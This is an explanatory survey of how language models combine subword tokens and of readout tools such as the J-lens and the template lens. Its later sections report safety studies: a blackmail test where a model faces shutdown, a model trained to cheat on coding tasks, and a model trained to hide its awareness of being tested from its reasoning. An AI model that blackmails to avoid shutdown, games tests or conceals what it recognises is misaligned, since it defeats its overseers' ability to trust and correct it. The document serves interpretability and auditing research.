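Offsets describe how one word relates to another. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, instead tested whether the vector for a whole word resembles the sum of its tokens' vectors. They used 3,432 English words that are single tokens in six models but can also be split into two other tokens, such as "limit" into "li" and "mit".

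They fed each piece to the model separately and added the two vectors at every layer. They then used Procrustes analysis to compare the sums with the vectors for the intact words. If each column of $X$ is a sum and the matching column of $Y$ is the intact word, the method looks for the matrix that brings them closest together:

$$W^* = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I} \lVert WX - Y \rVert_F$$

The condition on $W$ allows it to rotate or reflect the sums but not stretch them. A good fit therefore requires the two sets of vectors to have nearly the same arrangement already. Peng and colleagues calculated $W$ from 2,745 words and tested it on the other 687. They counted a success when the nearest intact word was the right one.

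Addition worked better than multiplying the vectors or taking their absolute difference, but the models fell into three groups:

| Models | Match between sums and intact words |
|---|---|
| Aya-expanse, Gemma2 | High, including in late layers |
| Falcon, Qwen2.5 | High in early layers, then falling |
| Llama 3, Llama 3.1 | Moderate at the input, then almost gone |

The versions of these models without instruction tuning showed the same pattern, so the differences probably come from pretraining. Peng and colleagues suspect the mix of training data, but the developers haven't disclosed enough about it to check.

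Peng and colleagues suggest that the Llama models may rely more on memorisation. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because a model that receives "li" and "mit" separately cannot join them. When they fed both pieces in together, the match in Llama's middle layers became high, as one would expect from a model that uses attention to join tokens.

A good match between a word and the sum of its parts' vectors isn't necessarily evidence of composition. No rule could work out the meaning of "limit" from "li" and "mit", but their sum might still point to the right word because it carries information about spelling. Peng and colleagues found that they could predict a word's length from the summed vectors much better than chance, most accurately in early layers and least accurately in the middle ones. The match was closer for words with internal structure, such as "prepared" and "sunrise",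 than for simple words, which is better evidence that meaningful parts matter.

They also trained a classifier to tell these two kinds of word apart. It scored over 80 per cent on the summed vectors in every model, against a baseline of about 56 per cent, even where the match with intact words was poor. But some of that accuracy could have come from recognising endings such as "-ed".

### New words by analogy

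A model could produce the right form of a new word by comparing it with similar words from its training text, without having learned a rule. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) looked for cases in which rules and analogies lead to different forms. English turns adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives in "-able" usually take "-ity" and those in "-ish" take "-ness", but adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" vary.

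The researchers invented 50 adjectives with each of these four endings and checked which of the two nouns GPT-J gave the higher probability. They chose GPT-J because its training text is public, so they could train two simpler models on the adjectives and nouns in it. One infers rules about endings. The other stores examples and picks the suffix whose examples are, in total, more similar to the new word. Each model had two versions, one counting every word once and the other counting every occurrence. The table shows how often their choices matched GPT-J's.

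| Ending | Rules, words | Rules, occurrences | Examples, words | Examples, occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

For example, given the invented adjective "pepulative", the rule model chose "-ity", which is more usual after "-tive". But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times, so the model that counts every occurrence chose "-ness", as GPT-J did. That model's overall lead is modest, though, and for adjectives ending in "-ive" it did not do significantly better than the rule model that counts occurrences.

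Hofmann and colleagues also considered a dual mechanism, with rules for regular endings and analogy for the rest. They argue that if GPT-J formed "selfishness" by rule, the word's frequency shouldn't affect how strongly the model prefers it. They measured how strongly GPT-J preferred each noun found in its training text to the unattested alternative, such as "selfishity". For every ending they tested, the preference was stronger for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for those with ten or fewer occurrences. The effect was smaller where GPT-J was already confident about rare nouns.

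This is good evidence against a model that uses only rules for regular endings. It is weaker evidence against a model that mixes rules with memory, because such a model could apply a general pattern and also be more confident about combinations that were frequent in its training data. Taft gave much the same reply when other psycholinguists took frequency effects as evidence that people store words whole.

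Even if GPT-J makes the same choices as an analogical model, it may not work the same way. *Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) shows how behaviour can mislead. An earlier study had found that GPT-2 began to distinguish classes of verbs about 50 training steps before it distinguished the verbs within a class, and took this as a sign that the model learned abstractions first. Houghton and Kapatsinski simulated learners that store each verb's statistics separately and can't generalise. One of these learners also appeared to learn the classes first in 85 per cent of runs. The measure for classes detects any consistent difference, however small, while the measure for individual verbs requires a difference of a certain size.

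GPT-J doesn't generalise quite as people do. Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 English speakers to choose nouns for the same invented adjectives. A model that stores examples and counts each word once matched the majority's choices best, at 76 per cent for "-ive" and 64 per cent for "-ous". GPT-J matched 63 and 50 per cent, and GPT-4 matched 44 and 40 per cent. People seem to be influenced by how many different words follow a pattern, while GPT-J and GPT-4 give more weight to words that occur often.

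People find rare words such as "precancellation" familiar because they recognise the parts. GPT-J, by contrast, gave rare complex words slightly lower probabilities than rare simple ones. But probability is a questionable measure of familiarity, because a model that predicts text well has to give rare words low probabilities even when their parts are recognisable.

### Two routes for copying

There is better evidence that models copy text through two separate mechanisms, with token heads copying tokens and concept heads copying the meanings of whole words. To find the concept heads, Feucht and colleagues gave a model a string of random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which is made up of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". They then repeated the string, stopping after "w". They copied each head's output from the position just before the second "w" into a run in which "waxwing" did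 not appear, and measured whether "ax" became more likely. The next token at that position is "w", so a head that makes "ax" more likely must carry information about more than the next token. To find token heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on only the next token.

Few heads scored highly on both measures. The concept heads weren't just copying several tokens at once, because no head had more than a third as much effect on the token after next when the tokens were random. With either group disabled, the models could still copy lists of ordinary English words, which suggests that either group is enough for that task.

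In another experiment, the researchers took the outputs of 80 of the concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to translate the Spanish word into Chinese. The heads therefore seem to pass on a meaning that the model can express in several languages.

The name "dual-route" comes from theories of how people read aloud, and models resemble human readers in one respect. In both, damage to one route leaves a rough version of the meaning intact. People with deep dyslexia can lose the ability to turn letters into sounds while keeping some access to meaning. One patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school". Models without their token heads make similar substitutions, paraphrasing sentences they should copy.

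But the likeness doesn't extend to how people recognise complex words. Token heads don't convert spelling into sound or divide "unhappiness" into morphemes. Concept heads would copy the finished vector from the end of a word whether the model had composed it or retrieved it. The two groups also don't race each other, as the routes do in dual-route theories of complex words. Attention heads add their outputs to the same residual stream, so both groups can contribute to one prediction. The division between the groups is also partly a matter of degree. A few heads copy both ways, and in OLMo-2-7b some of the main concept heads started as token heads during training.

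The two groups help explain why word forms are hard to classify. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) used the heads' weights to filter Llama-2-7b's vectors. With the concept heads' weights, sums such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing were correct 80 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for unfiltered vectors. For coding − code + dance = dancing, the token heads' weights worked better. Noun plurals worked with either set, but verbs ending in "-s" worked only with the token heads' weights, perhaps because that "-s" marks grammatical agreement and adds little meaning. A complex word can therefore be related to its base in both meaning and spelling, and a test may detect only one.

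### A graded mixture

Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, found a gradual change between composed and stored phrases, rather than the fairly sharp difference we might expect if models used a separate mechanism for each. They trained a classifier to recognise the vector for "up" when it is an ordinary preposition, and applied it to phrases such as "pick up". In OLMo-3 7B, the classifier's score was lower for more frequent phrases, and lower still when the verb made "up" easy to predict. Similarly, in experiments, people were slower to notice "up" in very common phrases.

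Even if the model has stored a frequent, predictable phrase whole, the word "up" remains easy to find in it. The average score was 8.25 on a log-odds scale, and it fell by 1.00 for each standard deviation increase in frequency and by 2.72 for each standard deviation increase in predictability. A phrase one standard deviation above average on both would score about 4.5, which still corresponds to a probability of about 99 per cent that the word is "up".

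Common phrases may also use "up" in less literal senses, which would lower the score even if the model doesn't store those phrases whole. To address this, the researchers trained another classifier that also had to recognise "up" inside words like "cup". The effect of frequency remained in all four text models, but the effect of predictability disappeared in one small model and reversed in another. Differences in meaning are therefore a less likely explanation, though still a possible one.

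Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured the remainder more directly, using words like "walk" that can be nouns or verbs. They averaged a model's vectors for each word in each class and split every average into four parts:

$$M(i,c) = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha$ is the part due to the word $i$, $\beta$ is the part due to the class $c$, and $\gamma$ is the remainder. Suppose one number in the vector averages 2 for "walk" as a noun and 6 as a verb, and 4 for "cook" as a noun and 12 as a verb. The overall mean is 6, "walk" averages 2 below it, and verbs average 3 above it. Adding these parts predicts 7 for "walk" as a verb, but the actual value is 6, so the remainder is −1.

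In six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the word's own part made up 66 to 85 per cent of the total, excluding the overall mean and variation between contexts. The class made up 4 to 8 per cent and the remainder 10 to 24 per cent. The remainder was almost absent at the input and grew through the layers. It also carried information, since a classifier could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses at least 90 per cent of the time in the two largest models after the researchers removed the direction that nouns and verbs share.

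Some remainder can appear even when there is nothing irregular to store. The researchers trained small networks on artificial languages, some of which followed a purely additive rule. On these languages, networks with a nonlinear layer still developed a detectable remainder in 45 per cent of runs, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. The remainder was typically only about half a per cent of the total, so this effect probably explains little of what the researchers found in language models.

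If models only retrieved words whole, it would be hard to explain why an offset works for a plural that has no token. The frequency effects for regular nouns are inconsistent with both pure composition and a strict division between regular and irregular words. A single network could produce all these results by adding general and word-specific information to the same vector, in proportions that depend on its training.

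The main weakness in the case for a mixture is that the evidence comes from different kinds of items. The study of nouns and verbs didn't test whether the remainder grows with frequency, and the study of "up" was about phrases. A more direct test would measure the remainder for regular forms such as "walked" across a wide range of frequencies, then remove it and see whether the model's answers get worse mainly for the common forms.

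## What does a readout limited to single tokens hide or distort?

Models hold information about whole words and phrases, but the readouts that take the least compute can produce only single tokens. These readouts work well when a concept has a one-token name. When it doesn't, the concept may be missing from the readout, appear as a fragment or be replaced by a related word, and the reader often can't tell which has happened. The tokenizer determines which concepts have one-token names, so a readout can also make one language seem to play a larger role in the model than another.

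### How the J-lens works

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They wanted to find out what a vector in a middle layer makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text.

A very small change to one number in that vector passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is a matrix showing how much each number in a final vector changes per unit of change in each number of the middle vector.

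The Jacobian for a single text reflects whatever the model happens to be doing with a concept in that text. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the model's general tendency, so they averaged over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the middle vector and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Each layer $\ell$ gets one matrix, which the researchers calculate once and then use for every text. To read a vector, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual last step:

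$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each token $w$ also has its own direction at each layer, $v_w$, which is the row for $w$ in the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. Apart from some rescaling, a token ranks high when $h_\ell$ has a large inner product with $v_w$. Researchers exchange these directions in a swap test.

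A toy case shows what the Jacobian corrects. Suppose vectors have only two numbers, and the unembedding matrix has the row (0, 1) for "Mars" and (1, 0) for "comet". The middle layer happens to store Mars in the first number instead of the second, so its vector is (3, 1). The logit lens gives "comet" a score of 3 and "Mars" a score of 1. If the later layers exchange the two numbers, then:

$$J_\ell h_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

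The J-lens therefore gives "Mars" 3 and "comet" 1.

The logit lens omits $J_\ell$, which does little harm in the last layers but more in earlier ones. The tuned lens also has a map for each layer, but one trained to match the model's final prediction. The table shows what the three lenses produced when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the colour of the fourth planet from the sun. Layers are numbered by depth from 0 to 100.

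| Lens | Map applied to the middle vector | Top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, then "Mars", then "red" |
| Tuned lens | Trained to predict the model's output | "red" from layer 38 onwards |
| J-lens | Average effect on present and later final vectors | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

The tuned lens doesn't show the step of identifying the planet. This is predictable, because the lens is trained to predict the model's final output, and the best prediction is the answer, whatever the model is doing at that layer.

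Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each of which required the model to work out a concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted next token. The J-lens ranked the hidden concepts higher than the other two lenses did in all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two of them and substantial in the other four. On questions like the one about Mars, removing a concept's J-lens direction changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction that either of the other lenses gave for it. The J-lens, which wasn't meant for predicting the next token, was the worst of the three at doing so.

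However, all the hidden concepts in these six sets were single-token words, so the comparison doesn't show how well any of the lenses handles concepts longer than one token.

### Concepts without a token

Gurnee and colleagues are explicit that the J-lens can name a concept only if the tokenizer's vocabulary contains a single-token name for it. The lens nevertheless ranks the whole vocabulary for any vector, so some token always comes first. Suppose the model has a direction $c$ for a concept without a token, and $r$ is everything else in the vector. The score of token $w$ then has two parts:

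$$\langle v_w, h \rangle = \langle v_w, c \rangle + \langle v_w, r \rangle$$

The first part measures how closely the token's direction lines up with the concept. If it is small for every token, $r$ determines the ranking and the concept is missing from the readout. If it is large for a token that begins the concept's name, the readout contains that fragment, and if it is large for a word with a related meaning, the readout contains that word instead.

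A possible example of a missing concept comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculating (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing down any steps. The J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in the order the calculation requires them. It also showed "doubled", which suggests that the model had merged "× 2" into one operation. When the researchers swapped "doubled" for "tripled", the answer changed from 49 to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

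No such label appeared for the last step. Gurnee and colleagues speculate that the model may have merged "+ 7" into one operation too, but no single token means "adding 7". The readout also didn't reveal the role of the operands in the first addition. Swapping 4 or 17 for another number had almost no effect on the answer, although the vocabulary has a token for each. A step can therefore be missing from the readout for reasons other than the lack of a single-token name.

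A single-token readout may show only the first piece of a word. In one safety test, the model works as an email assistant and learns that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. At one point in the text, the top J-lens tokens included "black", the start of "blackmail", and "ext", presumably the start of "extortion". In another prompt, where the model had to think of photosynthesis, the closest J-lens token was "phot".

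Someone who has read the prompt can probably complete these words. Without it, "black" looks like a colour and "phot" could be the start of "photograph". When Gong and colleagues gave five models the original prompt and the correct first token of a hidden concept, the models completed the concept's name in 89.9 per cent of cases. A fragment is therefore a good clue for someone who knows that it is a fragment and which one to complete, but a person looking at a list of 10 or 25 tokens has to work out both first. The reader also has to notice when separate tokens belong to one phrase, such as "prompt" and "injection" for "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads.

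The third possibility is that the readout shows a related word in place of the concept, which is harder to spot because the readout looks complete. In the blackmail test, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout early in the prompt, and the researchers took them as signs that the model had recognised an invented situation. "Fictional" also ranked high when the model was about to speak as a character in a role-play, where it seems to mean that the reply won't be in the model's usual voice. Gurnee and colleagues add that it might appear in a sincere conversation about novels. The same token can thus stand for at least three things, and no single token would distinguish "someone invented this to test me" from the others.

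A word in the readout can also name the right concept even though its direction is not the one the model uses. When Qwen3.6-27B calculates the lowest common multiple of two numbers, "gcd" appears in the J-lens. One way to get the answer is to multiply the numbers and divide by their greatest common divisor (gcd). Intervening on the J-lens direction for "gcd" didn't affect the answer. But researchers also derived a direction for each value of the divisor by averaging the model's vectors over problems that shared it. For 27 and 90, the divisor is 9 and the correct answer is 270. When the researchers swapped the direction for 9 with the direction for 3, the model sometimes answered 810, which is 27 × 90 / 3. Testing only the token's direction would have led them to wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the divisor.

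### The effect of a longer name

Gurnee and colleagues used 126 prompts to test how the length of a concept's name affects the J-lens. Each prompt required the model to think of an unstated concept whose name was one to four tokens long. They counted a success when the concept was among the lens's top ten entries. The J-lens did well on single-token concepts, but its success rate fell sharply as names got longer.

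Swap tests on 112 pairs of concepts showed the same problem. J-lens swaps worked much less often for the 59 pairs with multi-token names than for the 53 with single-token names. For example, the model correctly answered "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Exchanging the directions for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven", did not change the answer to "German".

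The J-lens's vocabulary is the most likely reason for most of the decline. Longer names are often rarer, so the models might represent those concepts less well. But the template lens, which derives a direction for each whole word, performed about equally well at every length on the same prompts, so the models evidently had usable representations of the concepts with longer names.

It might seem that averaging the scores of all a word's tokens would solve the problem. Gurnee and colleagues tried this and found that it didn't help. The arithmetic suggests one reason. For a word with tokens $w_1$ to $w_n$:

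$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \langle v_{w_i}, h \rangle = \Big\langle \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_{w_i},\; h \Big\rangle \le \max_i\, \langle v_{w_i}, h \rangle$$

The average can never exceed the score of the word's highest-scoring token. If "black" scored 8 and "mail" scored 2, "blackmail" would get 5, and every token with a score between 5 and 8 would rank above it, though below "black". The left-hand equality also shows that averaging the scores is the same as using the average of the tokens' directions. Averaging can therefore work only if that average direction is close to the model's direction for the whole word.

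Gong and colleagues tested how close it is, using 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models. They split each word in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and looked for the whole word whose J-lens direction was most similar to that of the fragments. The table shows how often that was the original word. Random guessing would be right 0.2 per cent of the time.

| Model | First fragment only | Average of both fragments |
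|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6% | 66.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.0% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.2% | 52.4% |

Fragments carry information about the whole word, and in four of the models the second fragment added further information. But even the best result was wrong for a third of the words, and the test had only 500 options, while a real readout has to pick from the entire vocabulary. These results fit the evidence that a model's joined vector for a word is more than a blend of its tokens.

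The same researchers found that the first tokens of hidden concepts stayed readable in the J-lens for names of two, three and four tokens. The two teams used different models and prompts, so this is compatible with the sharp decline in the other test. The finding suggests that many long concepts leave a fragment in the readout instead of disappearing from it.

### Do models think in English?

Chris Wendler and colleagues reported in 2024 that when Llama-2 processes non-English text, the logit lens often gives an English word in the middle layers before it gives the word in the right language. This and similar findings led to the popular claim that language models think in English.

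Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), the model answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the J-lens showed "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. It also showed "Chinese", as if the model were representing the language to answer in. When the researchers swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer became 长 ("long").

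The swap shows that the directions for these English words affect a Chinese answer, but not that the model first found the English word and then translated it. Suppose the model has a single, language-neutral direction for bigness. The directions for "big" and 大 would both line up with it, so exchanging either one for its counterpart would also change the activation along the shared direction. The English swap would then work even if the model made no special use of English. A better test would remove the part that the English directions share with the Chinese ones and swap only what remains.

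A single-token readout also gives English more chances to appear. English words often have several tokens each, for different endings, capitals and spacing, and any of them can reach the top ten. The Chinese words in this example have tokens too, so a lack of Chinese vocabulary can't explain why "big" appeared. A lack of vocabulary could explain English words appearing for many other languages, such as Odia, which Qwen3's tokenizer cuts into far smaller pieces than English. Even if a model processed an Odia text entirely in Odia, a token readout could show few Odia words.

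The J-lens sometimes shows this imbalance clearly. Gurnee and colleagues used it to label the parts of a transcoder, a network trained to imitate a feed-forward layer with features that each read one direction and write another. One feature, which helps produce the French word for "game", reads a direction whose top tokens include "game", "play", "spiel", "иг" and "ját". The first three are complete English and German words, but the last two are only the beginnings of the Russian *игра* and the Hungarian *játék*. The feature seems to respond to the idea of a game in any language, but someone who skipped the unreadable fragments would conclude that it responds more strongly to English and German.

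Models seem to share representations between languages, and in models trained mostly on English these representations may well be closest to English. The evidence that models reason in English words is weaker, because it comes largely from a readout with far more English words to choose from. The effects of training data and vocabulary are also hard to separate, since developers usually build a tokenizer from the same kind of text they train the model on. Comparing only concepts that have equally many single-token names in both languages would remove part of the readout's bias toward English, but not the effect of how much text in each language the model was trained on.

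### Chinese phrases in Qwen's vocabulary

The bias doesn't always favour English. When researchers fitted a J-lens to Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese model, Chinese tokens appeared even while the model was reading English. Some of them described a step in the model's processing rather than what the text was about.

The clearest examples are 什么意思 ("what does it mean"), two similar phrases, and 这句话 ("this sentence"). They appeared when a text's meaning or type was unclear, as in puns, crossword clues and isolated lines of verse. After a line about a drummer boy, they came just before words such as "poem" and "song". When the researchers began the prompt with "A poem:", the Chinese phrases mostly disappeared and words for types of text replaced them.

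The researchers then steered the model's vectors away from these phrases' directions. Normally, the model recognised "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun. When steered, it praised the nutritional value of boiled eggs. It also became worse at continuing a poem in rhyme and at responding to an invitation to play with words. Steering away from random tokens had little or no effect.

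This is reasonable evidence that the phrases are related to how Qwen interprets unclear text. But removing their directions from the vectors generally had no effect, and only steering further in the opposite direction did. The researchers think this is because the J-lens directions only approximate the ones the model uses, so removing them leaves part of the signal behind. For each prompt, they also chose the strongest steering that kept the answers coherent, and strong steering can have side effects that are hard to detect.

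Another Chinese token, 大概率 ("most likely"), appeared when a question had several reasonable answers. Without intervention, the model rarely committed to one answer. When asked where John went after running out of pencils, for example, it listed several kinds of shop, but with the token suppressed, it said he went to the stationery store.

These phrases have their own tokens largely because of how Chinese is written. Tokenizers usually don't merge text across spaces, so "what does it mean" can't be a single token in English, but Chinese is written without spaces. The phrases are in the vocabulary because they are common in Chinese text, and some of them happen to describe what a model is doing.

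With a typical English vocabulary, the same step might appear as "meaning", "mean", "what" or a question mark. "Mean" can also be an average or a word for unkind, and a reader couldn't tell from any of the others that the model was working out what kind of text it had. The step might also leave nothing recognisable in the readout. English-language models may therefore have it without anyone having noticed. Researchers could check this without using tokens to identify the step. They could average a model's vectors over unclear texts, subtract the average over the same texts with a clarifying label such as "A poem:", and see whether the resulting direction has similar effects in both kinds of model.

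The Qwen researchers also searched automatically for more tokens of this kind, in texts ranging from encyclopedia articles to coding sessions, and found fewer than they had hoped. They suspect that most such steps have no single-token name even in Chinese, but the search would have given the same result if models had few such steps.

### What a missing word can show

The strength of the evidence from a missing word depends on how often the readout would show the word if the concept were present. Call this rate $s$, and let $f$ be the rate at which the word appears when the concept is absent. If $p$ is the probability of the concept before anyone looks at the readout, then:

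$$P(\text{concept} \mid \text{no word}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose that $p$ is 50 per cent and $f$ is 5 per cent. For a concept with a one-token name, $s$ might be 90 per cent, and a missing word would reduce the probability from 50 to about 10 per cent. For a concept with a long name, $s$ might be only 30 per cent, and a missing word would reduce the probability only to about 42 per cent. These rates are invented, but the test of name length shows that the real ones also differ widely. In most cases, nobody has measured $s$ for the concept in question.

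Even a one-token name doesn't guarantee a high $s$. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to continue passages with lines of about equal length. The model broke its own lines in roughly the right place, so it must have had some information about their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the same kind of passage. In another experiment, a probe for tense responded strongly to past-tense sentences, but the word "past" ranked far down in the J-lens. The J-lens is meant to find what a model is ready to put into words, and much of what a model uses is outside the directions the lens can name.

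An automated auditor mistook a missing word for a missing concept. Gurnee and colleagues gave an AI agent the J-lens's top 25 tokens at one layer and asked it to check claims about conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. In one conversation, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka alone at three in the morning, and the model replied in Russian. A method that describes vectors in free text had indicated that the model took the user for a Russian speaker from the start of the message, before the word "vodka". The agent found no specifically Russian tokens at those early positions and concluded that the model had not represented the user as Russian-speaking there. It should have concluded only that the J-lens didn't show such a representation. The researchers acknowledge that the free-text description could also be wrong, so this case doesn't settle what the model had recognised.

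Some readouts make no sense to anyone. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these come from noise in the averaging, from concepts without a one-token name, or from real content that people fail to recognise.

### Word lists in audits

Safety researchers increasingly use readouts to look for concepts that are missing from a model's output, such as the possibility that it is being tested. They often list relevant words and count how often those words rank high in the readout. The count depends on what the model represents, which words have their own token, and which words the researchers thought to list.

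Such counts can work well for comparing closely related models. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, they counted how often "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" and their variants appeared in the J-lens's top ten at the start of the reply. The words were common in the cheating model and almost absent from a baseline model without that training. The difference is meaningful because the list was equally likely to work in both models.

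A low score is hard to interpret by itself. To measure whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test, Gurnee and colleagues took its average J-lens score for two words, "fictional" and "simulation", and subtracted its average score for a hundred unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar". The score rose when they steered the model towards the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away. But only ten of 16 sets of test prompts scored higher than ordinary conversations with users. In the other six, the model may not have suspected anything, or it may have recognised the test in terms that neither word captures. The researchers present the score as a proof of concept and expect a longer list of words to work better.

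A long list of words can still be incomplete. In another experiment, researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted and asked for them. This made the model more honest even without interruptions, and its average deception score on one test fell from 0.38 to 0.05. When they then removed the directions for 63 words connected with ethics and reflection, the score rose only to 0.23. The rest of the improvement must have come from words that weren't on the list or from changes that the J-lens doesn't capture.

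Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, measured how much the choice of words matters. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to leave that recognition out of its written reasoning. For each prompt, they then tried to predict whether the symbol would appear, using the model's vectors from before that point.

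The table compares two ways of scoring the J-lens, both applied to the vector just before the model starts reasoning. One is a readout the researchers name after Anthropic. The other uses a longer list of words and subtracts the score for words about real use from the score for words about tests. Each figure is the probability that a prompt with the symbol scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

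| Prompts | Anthropic readout | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| Tests with added cues (EvalAwareBench) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Requests with hints of a test (Triggers) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The median went from near chance to moderately good with the same lens and vectors. An auditor who used only the first readout might have concluded that the model had no hidden awareness of tests, or that the J-lens couldn't detect it. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the longer list was the best of 22 readouts on these same prompts. The reasoning problems are also a doubtful case, because the first word of the prompt almost completely determined whether the symbol appeared. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that neither the J-lens nor the other methods they tried could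 reliably detect the model's recognition.

The symbol is also an imperfect label. It mostly tracked whether a prompt looked like an exam question, and it rarely appeared on the safety tests unless the researchers told the model it was being evaluated.

Auditors can reduce these problems by choosing the words before looking at the results, and by including fragments and words from other languages. The list that Gurnee and colleagues used to remove signs of suspicion in the blackmail test contains "fict", "hypoth", "artific" and "evalu" as well as complete words. They took it from tokens that had already appeared in the readouts for those prompts, so it suits that test but is a poor basis for estimating how much it would miss elsewhere. Auditors could estimate $s$ using a separate set of prompts in which the model is known to have the concept.

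Such a list is also specific to one tokenizer. If a developer's next model has a larger vocabulary, "hypothetical" may become one token and "hypoth" may no longer appear. The count of listed words could then fall between versions even if suspicion of being tested is just as common in the new model.

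## How can a readout name longer words and phrases?

The J-lens gets a direction for each token by multiplying the token's row of the unembedding matrix by an averaged Jacobian. "Black hole" has no row, so there is nothing to multiply. Measuring how a vector affects the probability of the whole phrase is also awkward, because that probability is a product:

$$p(\text{black hole}) = p(\text{black}) \times p(\text{hole} \mid \text{black})$$

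The model computes the second factor only after "black" has appeared in the text, so a researcher would have to write out the beginning of every phrase, in every context, before taking derivatives. Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" avoids this work but gives "black hole" and "hole black" the same vector.

There are also too many possible phrases to try them all. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token strings, almost all of them nonsense. A method therefore needs a way to choose which phrases to consider, as well as a direction for each. The template lens uses a fixed list, while Concept Lens makes a new list for each prompt.

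Another option is to have the model write out the name. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, used task vectors, which set a model's task from inside, to make models write multi-token names from their internal vectors. This worked even for entities the models had not seen in training. But a written name doesn't give researchers a direction to rank against other concepts or use in a swap test.

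### The template lens

The template lens, from an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, starts from examples instead of derivatives. Gurnee and colleagues chose about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages for each one that lead up to the word but stop before using it. A passage for "blackmail" might describe a man who wants money to keep quiet about some photographs, and end with "The police called it". The passages for a word vary in topic and style so that averaging over them removes most of what is particular to each.

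They then ran the model over the passages and averaged its vectors at the last position to get $\mu_w$, the typical state of a model that is about to say $w$. The template is:

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over the passages for all words, and subtracting it removes whatever the ends of passages have in common. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the numbers in the vectors vary, both individually and together, and the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable. Multiplying by the inverse, known as whitening, gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot regardless of the word.

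Suppose each vector has only two numbers, which vary independently with variances of 100 and 1. The average for "blackmail" is 5 above the overall average in the first number and 2 above it in the second. Ignoring $\lambda$, the template is (5/100, 2/1), or (0.05, 2). The first number differs more, but its standard deviation is 10, so a difference of 5 is unremarkable. The template therefore puts almost all its weight on the second number.

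To read a vector, researchers take its inner product with each template from the same layer. This method does not use the unembedding matrix, so the word can have any number of tokens.

### Why averages can stand in for derivatives

A result in statistics called Stein's lemma gives some reason to expect templates to resemble J-lens directions. If $x$ has a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and $g$ is a smooth function, then:

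$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x-\mu)]$$

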